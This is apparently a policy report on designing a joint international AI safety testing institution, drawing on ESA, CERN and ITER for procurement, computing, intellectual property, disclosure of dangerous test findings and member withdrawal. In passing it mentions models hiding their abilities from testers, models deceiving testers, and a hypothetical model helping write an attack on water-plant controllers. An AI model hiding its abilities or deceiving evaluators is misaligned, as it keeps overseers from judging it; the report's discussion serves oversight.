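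Sources disagree about the current minimum return. SpaceNews, a trade publication, describes a guarantee that at least 85% of a member's contributions will return as contracts. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that in practice all members have coefficients between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years. Under the convention's formula, all members can't be below 1 at once, because their shares of contracts and their shares of contributions each add up to 100%. Both figures probably compare contracts with money paid in, some of which ESA spends on its own staff and buildings. If those overheads took 10%, a member with a coefficient of 0.95 would get back about 85% of its money.

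### The price of the rule

Critics say that geographic return makes projects slower and more expensive. In a report for the EU, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called it a major obstacle to competing in the launch market. Other critics have linked it to delays to the Ariane 6 rocket, which first flew in July 2024, about four years late. That delay is weak evidence by itself, because Vulcan, an American rocket whose maker was free to choose its suppliers, was also about four years late.

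In the example above, moving the work might not cost much directly. If the new suppliers charged 10% more for the €12 million of work, the programme would cost €1.2 million more, or 0.3%. Dividing a job among more firms than it needs probably costs more, since each firm needs a contract and supervision, and its parts must fit everyone else's. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* names fragmentation and the large control mechanism as the system's main limitations. Eurospace represents the companies that receive these contracts, so its criticism is more convincing.

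The rule also makes suppliers hard to replace. When ESA sought cheaper suppliers for the earlier Ariane 5, SpaceNews reported that any change risked alienating a government whose money the programme needed.

The main argument for geographic return is that governments would pay less without it. Eurospace finds it hard to imagine what could replace the public funding that the rule secures. Canada, which cooperates with ESA without being a full member, raised its commitment from €98 million in 2022 to €407.7 million in 2025, and the head of its space agency said the missions would directly benefit Canadian industry. But a good return does not always prevent cuts. Britain reduced its contribution at the 2025 meeting, soon after its return had reached 99p in the pound.

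### Choosing the firms before the money

ESA is trying to keep the link between payments and contracts without letting it determine who does the work. In June 2024, its members agreed on what officials called a "first step". ESA's director-general, Josef Aschbacher, suggested that the agency would hold a competition, choose the winner and only then ask governments for money, according to SpaceNews. In December 2024, a review group of governments, companies and ESA managers recommended keeping the link but tracking returns in fewer categories and making programmes more flexible.

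The first large trial was the European Launcher Challenge, a programme to support new rocket companies. ESA preselected five companies and let countries decide which to fund. The Space Review's *A big win for European space* reports that ESA asked for less than €500 million and received over €900 million. Governments evidently liked knowing which companies they were paying for, although the war in Ukraine and doubts about the United States had also made them keener on European rockets.

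In the worked example, this method would leave the contracts as they were and cut the state's payment from 20% to 15%. The institution would get the suppliers it wanted, but the countries whose firms had won more would have to cover the missing €20 million. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* describes a related change, planned for 2026, that lets main contractors assemble their best teams regardless of nationality and rework them later if necessary. France's space minister, Philippe Baptiste, wants to go further and abandon geographic return altogether.

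### CERN's balanced return

CERN uses a less strict system. It also compares each member's share of contracts with its share of contributions, and classes members as well balanced or poorly balanced. For most equipment, it seeks the lowest offer that meets the specification. If that offer comes from a well-balanced country, CERN can invite bidders from poorly balanced countries to match it, as long as their own offers were no more than 20% higher.

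Suppose a German firm offers magnets for €10 million and a Spanish firm asks for €11.5 million. If Spain is poorly balanced and Germany is not, the Spanish firm can win by dropping its price to €10 million. CERN still pays €10 million, which is the main advantage over moving contracts to a more expensive supplier. But the German firm loses despite making the best offer, and may not try so hard next time. The system also can't help a country with no firm within 20% of the best price.

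### How ITER divided a machine

ITER, a fusion experiment under construction in southern France, relies much more on in-kind supply. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States (ITER, 2026). The European Union, the host, bears 45.6% of the construction cost, and the other six bear 9.1% each. Members provide about nine-tenths of these contributions as components and buildings instead of cash.

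| Part | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| **Vacuum vessel**, the steel chamber for the fusion reaction, in nine sectors | Europe five, South Korea four |
| **Large D-shaped magnets**, including one spare | Europe ten, Japan nine |
| **Superconducting cable for those magnets** | China, Europe, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States |
| **Central magnet** | United States, with cable from Japan |
| **Cryostat**, the outer shell that keeps the magnets cold | India |
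| **Most buildings** | Europe |

Giving each type of part to one supplier would have been simpler, but the members divided the work because each wanted its own industry to learn how to make the parts a fusion power station would need. They are entitled to share much of the knowledge the project generates, but reading about how to weld a 440-tonne sector leaves a firm far behind one that has done it.

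Each part a member supplies to ITER has an agreed credit value, which counts towards that member's contribution whatever the part costs. This protects the other members if a manufacturer overspends. It also means nobody can give a reliable total cost for the project, since members buy in different currencies and don't all publish what they pay. If the central team changes a design, the extra cost may fall on a member that did not ask for the change.

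Authority was divided in the same way. The ITER Organization designs and assembles the machine and is responsible for its safety under French law. Each member has a domestic agency that holds the money and signs the contracts with manufacturers. For years the director-general was responsible for finishing the machine but could not give orders to the agencies that bought its parts. An outside management review in 2013 criticised slow decisions and weak leadership. In 2015 a new director-general, Bernard Bigot, obtained a joint board with the heads of the domestic agencies and a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

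### Delay and cost

When ITER's members signed its treaty in 2006, they expected the first test with hot, electrically charged gas, called first plasma, in 2016. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* reports that a schedule agreed in 2016 delayed first plasma to 2025 and set 2035 as the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for producing large amounts of fusion energy.

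Two faults then delayed the project. Vacuum vessel sectors made in South Korea had edges the wrong shape for welding, and corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the magnets. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator withheld permission to start welding the vessel together.

In June 2024 ITER proposed a new schedule that put deuterium-only fusion experiments in 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. The schedule moved operation with tritium to 2039 and added about €5 billion to the cost. ITER's members endorsed the overall approach that November (ITER (2024)).

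The start of operations therefore slipped by about nine years. According to a presentation by the ITER scientist Becoulet, the 2016 plan aimed to produce any symbolic plasma as quickly as possible. The new plan completes more of the machine before starting, so the four-year delay to operation with tritium is a fairer measure.

Auditors have mostly examined individual members' costs. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that the estimate for Europe's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion, or about 19%, to €25.8 billion, and doubted whether the EU could finance it (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that the estimated American cost had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006. One reason was that engineers had priced the hardware before finishing the designs.

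### How much was due to in-kind supply?

Some of these problems would have happened to any buyer. Few manufacturers had made anything like the thermal shields, so a single government ordering them from a single company could also have received corroded pipes. The National Ignition Facility, which the US government built by itself to study fusion with lasers, opened about five years late and cost almost four times its original budget.

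In-kind supply made other problems worse. Two sets of manufacturers had to produce vessel sectors that would fit together, under contracts the central team did not control. Changes took longer because the team had to negotiate them with the agencies as well as the engineers. The welding was difficult and responsibility for it was split among several organisations, and both probably contributed to the vessel's badly shaped edges.

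ITER's recent record suggests that divided authority did more harm than in-kind supply itself. The members still supply the parts, but the project has improved since the changes that *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) describes: a reorganisation, changes to major contracts, repairs and renewed trust with the regulator. ITER (2025) reports that in 2024 and 2025 the project was slightly ahead of schedule and spending less than planned. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine sector modules almost six months early, according to *In pictures* (World Nuclear News, 2026), and Europe delivered its last vessel sector that autumn (*Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, World Nuclear News, 2026). Although Barabaschi runs ITER and is judging his own reforms, and the project is being measured against a schedule it had just relaxed, installing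 a module early is still a real achievement.

In-kind supply also makes a member hard to exclude. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia has kept its role in ITER despite EU sanctions. Other members could replace a cash contribution more quickly than a magnet that workers at one country's factory have spent years learning to make.

### Geographic return for chips

ESA's formula would work badly for AI chips, because a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones. Suppose an institution places €400 million in contracts and €280 million goes to American chip companies. If the United States is not a member, the formula excludes that €280 million, because it covers only contracts among members. A state that pays 20% would then need €21.6 million of the remaining €120 million to reach a floor of 0.9. The institution could probably manage this by spreading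 contracts for software, construction and maintenance among its members.

If the United States is a member and also pays 20%, its coefficient is 3.5. The other members pay 80% and receive 30% of the contracts, so their average coefficient is 0.375, and the institution could raise it to 0.8 only by buying much worse chips or far fewer of them. Under ESA's newer method, which adjusts payments to match contracts, the United States would pay 70% of the bill, making the institution dependent on one government. The members should leave chips out of the calculation and could use CERN's matching rule for everything else.

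Without such an exception, companies would find ways round the rule. A Finnish firm could buy American chips, put them in cabinets and sell them as Finnish computers. ESA decides a company's nationality partly by where its headquarters and research centres are and where it does the work. An AI institution could use similar criteria to stop this.

### Renting and owning

Owning chips saves an institution money only if it uses them heavily. Juijn and colleagues' estimate comes to about €30,000 a year for each superchip. Suppose electricity and staff bring this to €40,000, and renting a similar superchip costs €8 an hour. Owning is then cheaper only if the superchip is busy for more than 5,000 hours a year, or 57% of the time.

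Long-term research could keep machines busy enough to be worth owning, but testing comes in bursts before companies release new models. The institution should therefore own enough chips for its steady work and rent more at busy times. It may also want to own a small secure computer for unreleased models, even if it is often idle.

Because the equipment becomes outdated quickly, officials who specify an exact chip and then take eighteen months to choose a supplier will receive an old design. They could instead sign a longer-term agreement that sets the required performance and a pricing formula, and choose the model shortly before delivery. ESA's five-year reviews would be too slow for AI, because a country that lost out on one generation of chips might not be compensated until the next.

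### Computing time from members and companies

Members could contribute computers in kind more easily than ITER's members contribute magnets, if each supplies a complete system. A state might offer 10 million chip-hours a year on its national supercomputer. Splitting one data centre among members, with chips from one and cooling from another, would recreate ITER's problems for no good reason. Complete systems can still cause problems if they use different chips and software. Differences in software alone changed a model's scores in the Network's first joint exercise, so the institution should run some of the same tests on every system.

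The members should agree in advance how to value donated computing time. A fair value is what the institution would otherwise have paid, which may be well below the advertised price. If a donor advertises its machines at €10 an hour but the institution could rent similar ones for €6, the donor should get credit for €6 an hour. A member that fails to deliver should owe the difference in cash, and the director should be able to spend it on other computers without asking that member. ITER's director-general lacked this kind of power for years.

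Rented and donated computers can also make the institution dependent on companies whose models it tests. Google rents out computing power and develops the Gemini models. Microsoft and Amazon also rent it out, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. If a tester examined Gemini on Google's machines, Google might learn when the tests ran and how much computing they used, and a dispute over the results could put the tester's access to the machines at risk. A rival that had lent the tester its own model would worry even more about the tester running it on Google's machines.

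The institution could use Google's computers for published research and a different supplier for tests of Google's models. Its contracts should forbid suppliers from inspecting its work and require long notice before they cut off service. Even if it bought more chips, it would still need Google's cooperation to test Google's closed models.

### Export controls

An institution that owns American chips may not be free to decide who uses them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

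A joint institution could therefore need an American licence to let a Chinese company run large safety experiments on its computers, even if the computers were in Geneva and the United States was not a member. Immunity from Swiss courts would not help if the supplier refused to deliver the chips. The rule concerns companies, so Chinese universities might find it easier to take part, but a cautious supplier could still refuse until the US government confirmed this.

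If China joined, the institution could buy Chinese chips for a shared research programme and keep a separate computer with American chips for members that could lawfully use it. This would cost more and might slow the shared programme, but it would be safer than depending on a licence that the US government could withdraw. The founders need to decide before they order any equipment. If a Chinese company became eligible to use an American-chip computer two years into the computer's four-year life, and the US government refused a licence, the institution would have to exclude the company or buy other chips for it.

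## Who owns the results, and who may publish them?

An AI safety institution will soon hold information that companies and governments want to own, copy or suppress. Suppose it tests an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model belongs to the company that lent it, and the main danger is theft. The test questions belong to whoever wrote them, perhaps a member's national institute, and they become less useful if they leak into training data. The results are scores and transcripts. Nobody can own a fact such as a score, so control over the results depends mainly on what the institution has promised in its contracts.

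The same work may produce safety methods and software, such as a better way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities. These normally belong to the researchers' employer, and the main risk is that too few developers use them. A researcher may also invent something patentable, such as a chip component that records how much computation a developer has used. If one member patented the invention alone, that member could charge the others for using something they had all paid for.

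If the institution kept everything secret to protect the model, it would also withhold the results and the methods. It needs separate rules for the model, the results and the methods.

### Patents, secrets and licences

Copyright covers text and software code, but not the ideas or facts in them. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years, in exchange for a public description of it. In much of the world, an inventor who publishes before applying can no longer patent the invention. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes care to keep confidential. Legal protection ends when the information becomes public, and it does not stop a rival from discovering it independently. Companies treat unreleased models mainly as trade secrets, partly because courts have not settled whether copyright covers the numbers that make up a model.

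A licence is permission to use something that belongs to someone else. The owner can charge for it, limit it to one purpose or reserve the right to withdraw it.

Joint projects also divide intellectual property into background property, which a participant brings in, and generated property, which the project produces. The British institute's Inspect software, which runs tests on AI models, would be background property if Britain contributed it to a joint institution. A new tool that the joint institution's staff wrote to work with Inspect would be generated property.

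### CERN's duty to publish

Under Article II of CERN's convention, the organisation's results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The convention sets no deadline and makes no exception for dangerous results. The founders hardly needed such an exception, because the same sentence rules out military work and the field they chose had few secrets.

The security clause in Article III lets a member withhold information "in its possession" if it considers that sharing the information would harm its security. Each member judges this for itself, so the others cannot overrule it. The clause covers only what a member holds, not what CERN discovers. With the same wording, a government could keep its classified test questions out of a joint AI institution but could not use the clause to stop the institution from publishing a test result.

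Article II protects well against the suppression of results, but it would also oblige an AI institution to publish a working cyberattack, even one its staff developed for civilian research.

### ITER's division of property

ITER's members expected their project to produce valuable technology, so they wrote much more detailed rules. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) has an annex that sets out who owns each kind of property and what the owner must let others do with it.

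| Property | Owner | Use in public fusion research | Commercial use in fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generated by a member or its contractor** | The member or contractor, depending on national law | Free, irrevocable licence for the other members and ITER | Licence for members on terms at least as good as the owner offers anyone else |
| **Generated by ITER itself** | ITER | Free, irrevocable licence for members | Licence for members on terms at least as good as ITER offers anyone else |
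| **Background property needed to run or repair the machine** | The original owner | Free, irrevocable licence for the other members and ITER | The owner must try to license it or make the part available |
| **Background trade secrets needed for the same purposes** | The original owner | ITER may use them free for its own machine; the owner must try to license them to members, or sell them the part, for a fee | The owner must try to license them or make the part available |

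For uses outside fusion, the ITER agreement only encourages members to license what they own. It protects know-how as a secret only if the owner has written it down, kept it in confidence and shared it only with people who had a duty to keep it confidential. Anyone who gives ITER such information must mark it as confidential, and ITER must pay for any damage caused by misusing it.

ITER also owns whatever its staff invent, including staff on loan from members. An AI institution would need this rule, since national institutes might otherwise claim the work of specialists they had lent. ITER also owns the inventions of visiting researchers who take part in its general programme, unless the council agrees otherwise.

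Like CERN, ITER must publish its scientific results or make them widely available, but it may first wait for "a reasonable period" to allow time for patent applications. The ITER agreement does not mention danger as a reason to delay publication.

Article 20 requires ITER and its members to use the technology they receive or generate under the agreement only for peaceful purposes. CERN's convention restricts the organisation's own work, whereas this rule also restricts what members later do with the technology. A similar rule for AI would give members grounds to object if another member turned the institution's hacking tests into weapons. It would be hard to enforce. ITER's agreement provides for consultation and mediation but not inspections or penalties, and governments might disagree about whether spying is peaceful.

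The same article says that no member has to transfer technology against its own export laws. This exception is tolerable for magnets, but it would severely weaken an AI agreement, because a government could avoid its duty to share a model or method just by tightening its export rules.

### Matching the rules to AI

CERN's duty to publish suits safety methods and most software. If a laboratory finds a way to stop models from deceiving their testers, it should want every developer to use it, including those in countries that have not joined. Under ITER's rules, the council must unanimously agree on the conditions for licensing companies outside the membership. If the United States stayed out, one hostile member could therefore keep the method from most of the leading developers. The institution should license safety methods free to everyone and withhold only the parts that would help an attacker.

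ITER's short delay suits inventions. The institution could apply for a patent, publish the details and then let anyone use the invention for safety free of charge. It could often skip the patent, since publication alone normally prevents anyone else from patenting the invention later.

ITER's treatment of trade secrets is the better starting point for test questions. Whoever wrote the questions would keep ownership, and the institution could use them only for agreed tests. But if the questions stayed secret forever, nobody outside could check whether the tests were any good. The institution should publish questions once it has replaced them, except those that would teach someone how to carry out an attack.

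ITER's rules let the original owner keep its intellectual property, which is also the right starting point for a company's model. However, no developer would give an institution an irrevocable licence to a model worth billions of dollars. Permission to use the model should end when the test ends, and member states should receive no licence.

The institution should have a duty to publish its results, as CERN does, with an exception only for dangerous details. That exception should expire unless somebody independent renews it. Transcripts of a model's answers need extra care, because a rival could use a large collection of them to train its own model.

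### How testers get access in 2026

Testers still depend mostly on AI companies' consent. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026), the British defence think tank RUSI described access standards as fragmented, with companies setting them ad hoc for different groups.

The American centre, CAISI, relies on agreements with developers, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), these agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers need these versions to find out what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals, but they are also the most dangerous to lose. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* adds that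 the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

President Trump then ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for government access to models before release. Under his order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials assess models with a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which are capable enough at hacking to be covered. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and works with the government to choose some of those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

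At best, a joint institution could be one of the trusted partners. It would then receive an American model after the US government had finished with it, perhaps only days before the public did.

Founders can't yet plan around the details of the White House framework for testing AI models. Officials finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

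The US government also has stronger powers than a voluntary framework. According to War on the Rocks, the commerce secretary told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own employees. The models became available again on 1 July. If a joint institution had been testing them in Geneva, most of its staff would have had to stop work that day. Stan reported that in September Anthropic did not give the British institute its newer Mythos 5.1, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners.

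The developers' promises in Paris to disclose risks and support outside evaluation would not have prevented either episode, and they let companies keep their existing arrangements. The signatories also promised to publish only their "non-sensitive findings". The text published by the Government of the Netherlands does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive, and whoever makes that decision will largely control publication.

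### What a company would need from a joint body

A developer would worry first about the number of governments involved. If each of 20 members independently had a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company that trusts the British institute might refuse to share secrets with a 20-member body.

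A company would therefore want only the institution's staff to see its model, with the treaty protections described earlier. Where possible, it would prefer testers to use the model remotely or at the company's offices, to avoid handing over a copy. It would also want a list of the people with access, a ban on using the model's answers to train other models, and proof that the institution had deleted any copy after the test. The contract would need an arbitration clause and a promise of compensation.

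The developer would also need its home government's permission. Before testing starts, an American developer should get a licence that names the institution, covers its foreign staff and lets it report the results. The institution would still be exposed if the US government revoked the licence.

In return, the institution should require the company to supply both the version it plans to release and one without safeguards, early enough for a proper test. The company could check a draft report for trade secrets, but it should not be able to choose the tests or veto the conclusions.

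### A proposal for sharing information

National institutes have the same problem when they decide what to tell their partners. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a test for the British and American institutes to apply to information that would be useful to the Network. They would ask whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked. If both answers are no, they should share it. If either is yes, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

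This produces three categories:

- "No Brainers" are safe to share by default. They include lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software such as Inspect, and definitions of an AI incident.
- The "Gray Area" includes early safety research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, and evaluation results shared after a model's release.
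- "High Trust" information includes results shared before release, access to unreleased models, companies' reports of cyberattacks on themselves, and proprietary information such as a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

Thurnherr argues that sharing makes it easier for institutes to agree on standards, avoid duplicating work and trust one another. Common standards would also spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to a country with weak rules. But a company that felt betrayed could stop cooperating with an institute that had no power to compel it. Leaked methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals do the same, and even leaked scores might show them which abilities were worth pursuing.

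The proposal is sensible for routine work, but its default is dangerous in an emergency. Other countries most need to know about a serious threat before a model is released, when the test result would still be in the "High Trust" category. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories need dividing further and suggests that less detailed reports of cyberattacks might be shareable. This could also work for test results, because a government can protect its hospitals or power stations without knowing exactly how an attack works.

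### A dangerous finding before release

Suppose a joint institution is testing an American company's model three weeks before its planned release. The model helps a tester with little training write a working attack on the electronic controllers that run pumps in water treatment plants. A second tester repeats the attack within a day. The institution now has two problems to report, a flaw in the controllers and a model that helps people exploit it.

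The time limits below are suggestions, and they run from the moment the second tester confirms the result.

| Recipient | Time limit | What it receives | What the institution withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI company** | 24 hours | Full transcripts and the instructions that produced the attack | Unrelated test questions |
| **Controller manufacturer** | 24 hours | The flaw and how to reproduce it | The name of the AI company |
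| **Host state's cybersecurity agency** | 48 hours | The equipment at risk, how serious the danger is and how to defend against it | The model and the working attack |
| **Every member's cybersecurity agency** | 72 hours | The same warning as the host state | The model and the working attack |
| **Public** | The day of release, or after 90 days if the model is still unreleased | The type of danger, its severity and whether the company has fixed it | The working attack and any detail that would help someone recreate it |

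The company should have five days to reply with corrections and a plan. It could train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter or postpone the release. The institution would then repeat the test. The manufacturer may need longer, because plant operators have to install its fix without interrupting the water supply.

The host gets its warning a day early because its agency may have to protect the institution as well as the country's water. A longer head start would be hard to justify to the other members. The company's home government will probably hear from the company. According to The Straits Times, the US government's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. However, a dangerous result in a controlled test may not count as an incident.

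The 90-day limit comes from computer security. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2025 it has also announced its reports within about a week of making them, without explaining how to exploit the flaws. An AI institution could do the same, and leave out the model's name if the company had not yet announced the model.

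If the company planned to publish the model's weights, a notice on the day of release would come too late, because nobody can recall the copies. The institution should be free to warn the public a few days earlier if the company refuses to wait. Criminals might learn from the warning which model to download, so the institution should issue it only after asking the company and its home government to delay the release.

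Other developers may have models with the same ability. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies could learn from one another's failures by sharing incidents, but that fear of antitrust law may deter them. The joint institution could send all these developers the same warning. The warning should leave out prices, release dates and other information that competitors could use to coordinate their business.

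### Where someone could block publication

The company could object that the report contains trade secrets. The institution should give it the same five days to mark the passages that do, and treat silence as consent. If the company and the institution disagree, an independent panel could decide within another five days which passages to remove. The report would still have to state how severe the danger is and that the company released the model without a repair.

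The company could also withdraw the model before a second round of tests. A contract can forbid this during an agreed testing period, but the institution may be unable to enforce it in time. If the company does withdraw the model, the institution should publish its original finding and say that the company ended access. Publishing might make the company less willing to cooperate next time, but an institution that stayed silent to keep its access would soon be unable to warn anyone about what it finds.

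The host state might want to classify the discovery of a flaw, perhaps because its intelligence service would like to use it. The treaty should bar members from classifying the institution's own results. A member could still withhold its own secrets, as at CERN, but it could not classify a discovery just because the institution had used some of its information.

The company's home government is harder to restrain, especially if it has not joined. It could tell the company that the test results contain controlled technology and that the institution needs a licence to share them. A licence agreed in advance reduces this risk. The institution should also leave the company's technical information out of its public notice, so that export rules cover less of it.

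The other members could try to delay publication through the council. They might have a good reason, such as half the water plants in one country still lacking the repair. The director should therefore publish the notice on the due date unless two-thirds of the members vote to delay it. They could delay it only once, for at most 30 days, and only to protect the public from an attack. A member whose company made the model should not vote.

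After that, only the panel could keep technical details secret, and it would have to review them every six months. Its members would need security clearance and protection from dismissal. Some details, such as a recipe for a biological weapon, might stay secret for decades, but the public would still know that the test had taken place and how serious the result was.

None of this helps if the institution never writes the report. Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them so that others can notice when results go unpublished. An AI institution could record every test in a confidential register and publish the entry when the company releases the model. Staff who believed that a manager had suppressed a finding could take it directly to the panel.

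## What happens when a member leaves or stops paying?

A member that leaves a joint AI institution stops contributing and may take back a supercomputer it had lent. Its officials will still remember what they learned about other countries' tests. An exit clause therefore needs a minimum membership term, a notice period, and rules on unpaid commitments, equipment, staff, data, secrets and closure costs. The treaties of existing laboratories cover only some of these.

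### How to leave CERN

Article XII of CERN's convention allows a member to give written notice of withdrawal once the convention has been in force for seven years. The member then leaves at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gave notice, or later if it prefers.

The seven years began when the convention took effect on 29 September 1954 and ended in September 1961, so new members do not have to serve a seven-year minimum term. A state that joined in January 2027 could give notice that same month and leave on 31 December 2028. If it gave notice in December 2027, it would also leave on 31 December 2028, so the notice period ranges from about one year to almost two.

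The original seven years covered the construction of CERN's first accelerators, when a departure would have done the most damage. Yugoslavia, one of the twelve founders, left in 1961 because of the cost. This was earlier than the clause allowed, so the other members seem to have permitted it. Spain joined in 1961, left at the end of 1968 and returned in 1983. The convention required the same unanimous consent for its return as for a new applicant.

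Under the text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953), a state may also withdraw from a single CERN programme with the same notice, but it must stay in at least one part of the basic programme to remain a member. The council can set a minimum period for taking part in a programme if it also limits what the programme may spend in that time. A state can't avoid this commitment by leaving CERN altogether.

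This rule would suit AI better than a long minimum term for the whole institution. Members could commit to a shared computer for four years, about as long as its chips last, and know their maximum cost. They could still leave a grant programme sooner.

### Members that do not pay

A CERN member loses its vote when its unpaid contributions exceed the total due for the current and previous years. Suppose a state owes 10 million francs a year and stops paying completely. It keeps its vote for two years and loses it in the third, when its debt reaches 30 million. Two-thirds of all members can let a state keep its vote if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control.

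In 2011, during its debt crisis, Greece had to choose between paying its CERN fees and funding its own research institutes, according to Curl. CERN agreed to a new payment plan that temporarily suspended the fees, and Greece remained a member. The other members could afford this because Greece paid only a small share of the budget.

The United States' dispute with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, was harder to resolve. In 2011 the United States, which had supplied 22% of UNESCO's budget, stopped paying because American law forbids funding UN agencies that admit Palestine as a member. It lost its vote in 2013 but still did not pay, and it left at the end of 2018. It agreed to pay off about $619 million in debt only when a later American government wanted to return, which it did in 2023.

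Curl suggests that an AI organisation could also suspend a debtor's access to reports, meetings, model evaluations, computing power or emergency help. Most of these would be reasonable penalties, but withholding emergency help could endanger people who have no control over their government's payments. CERN's two-year tolerance for non-payment would be too long for an institution whose computers last only four years. The AI organisation could suspend a debtor's vote and access to sensitive results after one year, while still sending every member warnings about dangerous models.

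### Expulsion and dissolution

Under Article XIII of CERN's convention, two-thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to fulfil its obligations. This covers failing to pay contributions, and probably trying to give orders to CERN's staff. It may not cover conduct unrelated to CERN, such as invading a neighbour.

CERN dissolves automatically if it has fewer than five members, and the members can also agree to dissolve it. The host state then winds it up. Any surplus goes to the remaining members in proportion to everything they have paid since joining, and the same members must cover any deficit.

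If only the remaining members must cover the deficit when an institution closes, a member that expects a deficit has a reason to leave first. Its departure increases the others' shares and gives them a reason to leave too. CERN, with 25 members, is in little danger of this, but an AI institution with six members and the same rules would close after two departures. Its treaty could discourage a rush to leave by requiring any state that left in the three years before closure to pay its share of the deficit.

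### Leaving by choice

The United States left ITER, the fusion project, before anything had been built. It had agreed in 1992 to design the machine with the European Union, Japan and Russia. When the agreement expired in July 1998, the others extended it, but Congress refused to keep paying and the United States withdrew over the following year. The project's design centre in San Diego closed. The remaining partners paid for the rest of the design and chose a smaller machine at about half the estimated cost. They might have chosen a smaller machine anyway, since all four partners had found the original too expensive.

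The United States announced its return in January 2003, in time to negotiate the ITER treaty. That treaty made leaving much harder. No member could give notice in the first ten years, and the host cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its full share of construction, and if it leaves once the machine is operating, it must also help pay for decommissioning. Even so, the treaty could not guarantee annual funding. For 2008, Congress removed nearly all of the $160 million that the American government had requested for ITER.

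Britain's departure from Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, was slower and more complicated. Britain gave notice in March 2017, when it also gave notice to leave the EU, and left on 31 January 2020. Most arrangements continued until the end of 2020. Britain had to set up its own system for inspecting nuclear material and sign new agreements with the IAEA and with supplier countries. It also took ownership of Euratom's inspection equipment in Britain and paid Euratom for it.

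Euratom also funded most of the work at JET, a fusion experiment in Oxfordshire. During the exit negotiations, the British government promised to cover its share of the cost, and JET kept running until December 2023, when it closed as planned. Britain had intended to rejoin Euratom's research programme, and ITER through it, but decided in September 2023 to spend up to £650 million on its own fusion research. Euratom's share of ITER's construction did not change, so the remaining EU countries had to pay it without Britain.

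Both departures were fairly orderly. The American commitment had expired, and Britain had almost four years to replace what it was losing. A government that quit an AI testing body during a dispute over an unreleased model would probably want to leave much faster.

### How CERN ended its cooperation with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and its institutes took part in experiments under a cooperation agreement. On 8 March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations, as Control Design's *CERN council responds to Russian invasion of Ukraine* reports. It also suspended the observer status of JINR, an international research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, according to CERN Courier.

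In June 2022, CERN announced that it intended to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024 (CERN, 2022). The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, although some continued after moving to institutes elsewhere. CERN and its other partners took over their tasks and had to replace equipment that Russia had promised for an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider. The break was incomplete because CERN kept its separate agreement with JINR, an international research institute in Russia.

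CERN could do this without proving that Russia had broken a rule, because it only had to let an agreement expire. The delay of more than two years also gave the experiments time to train replacements. An AI institution could offer similar fixed-term agreements to states its members do not yet trust. It would also need the power to suspend access immediately, since a partner could copy many test questions in two years.

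### A shareholder that cannot take part

Russia's position at the European XFEL, the X-ray laser near Hamburg, is much harder to end because Russia is a full shareholder. It held 26.24% of the shares in 2010, according to Witte. It had also promised €250 million towards construction, which made the project dependent on Russia. According to Cramer, in *Russia's invasion has upended the politics of Europe's largest research facilities*, this money filled a gap left when countries including Spain and Italy reduced their commitments after the 2008 financial crisis.

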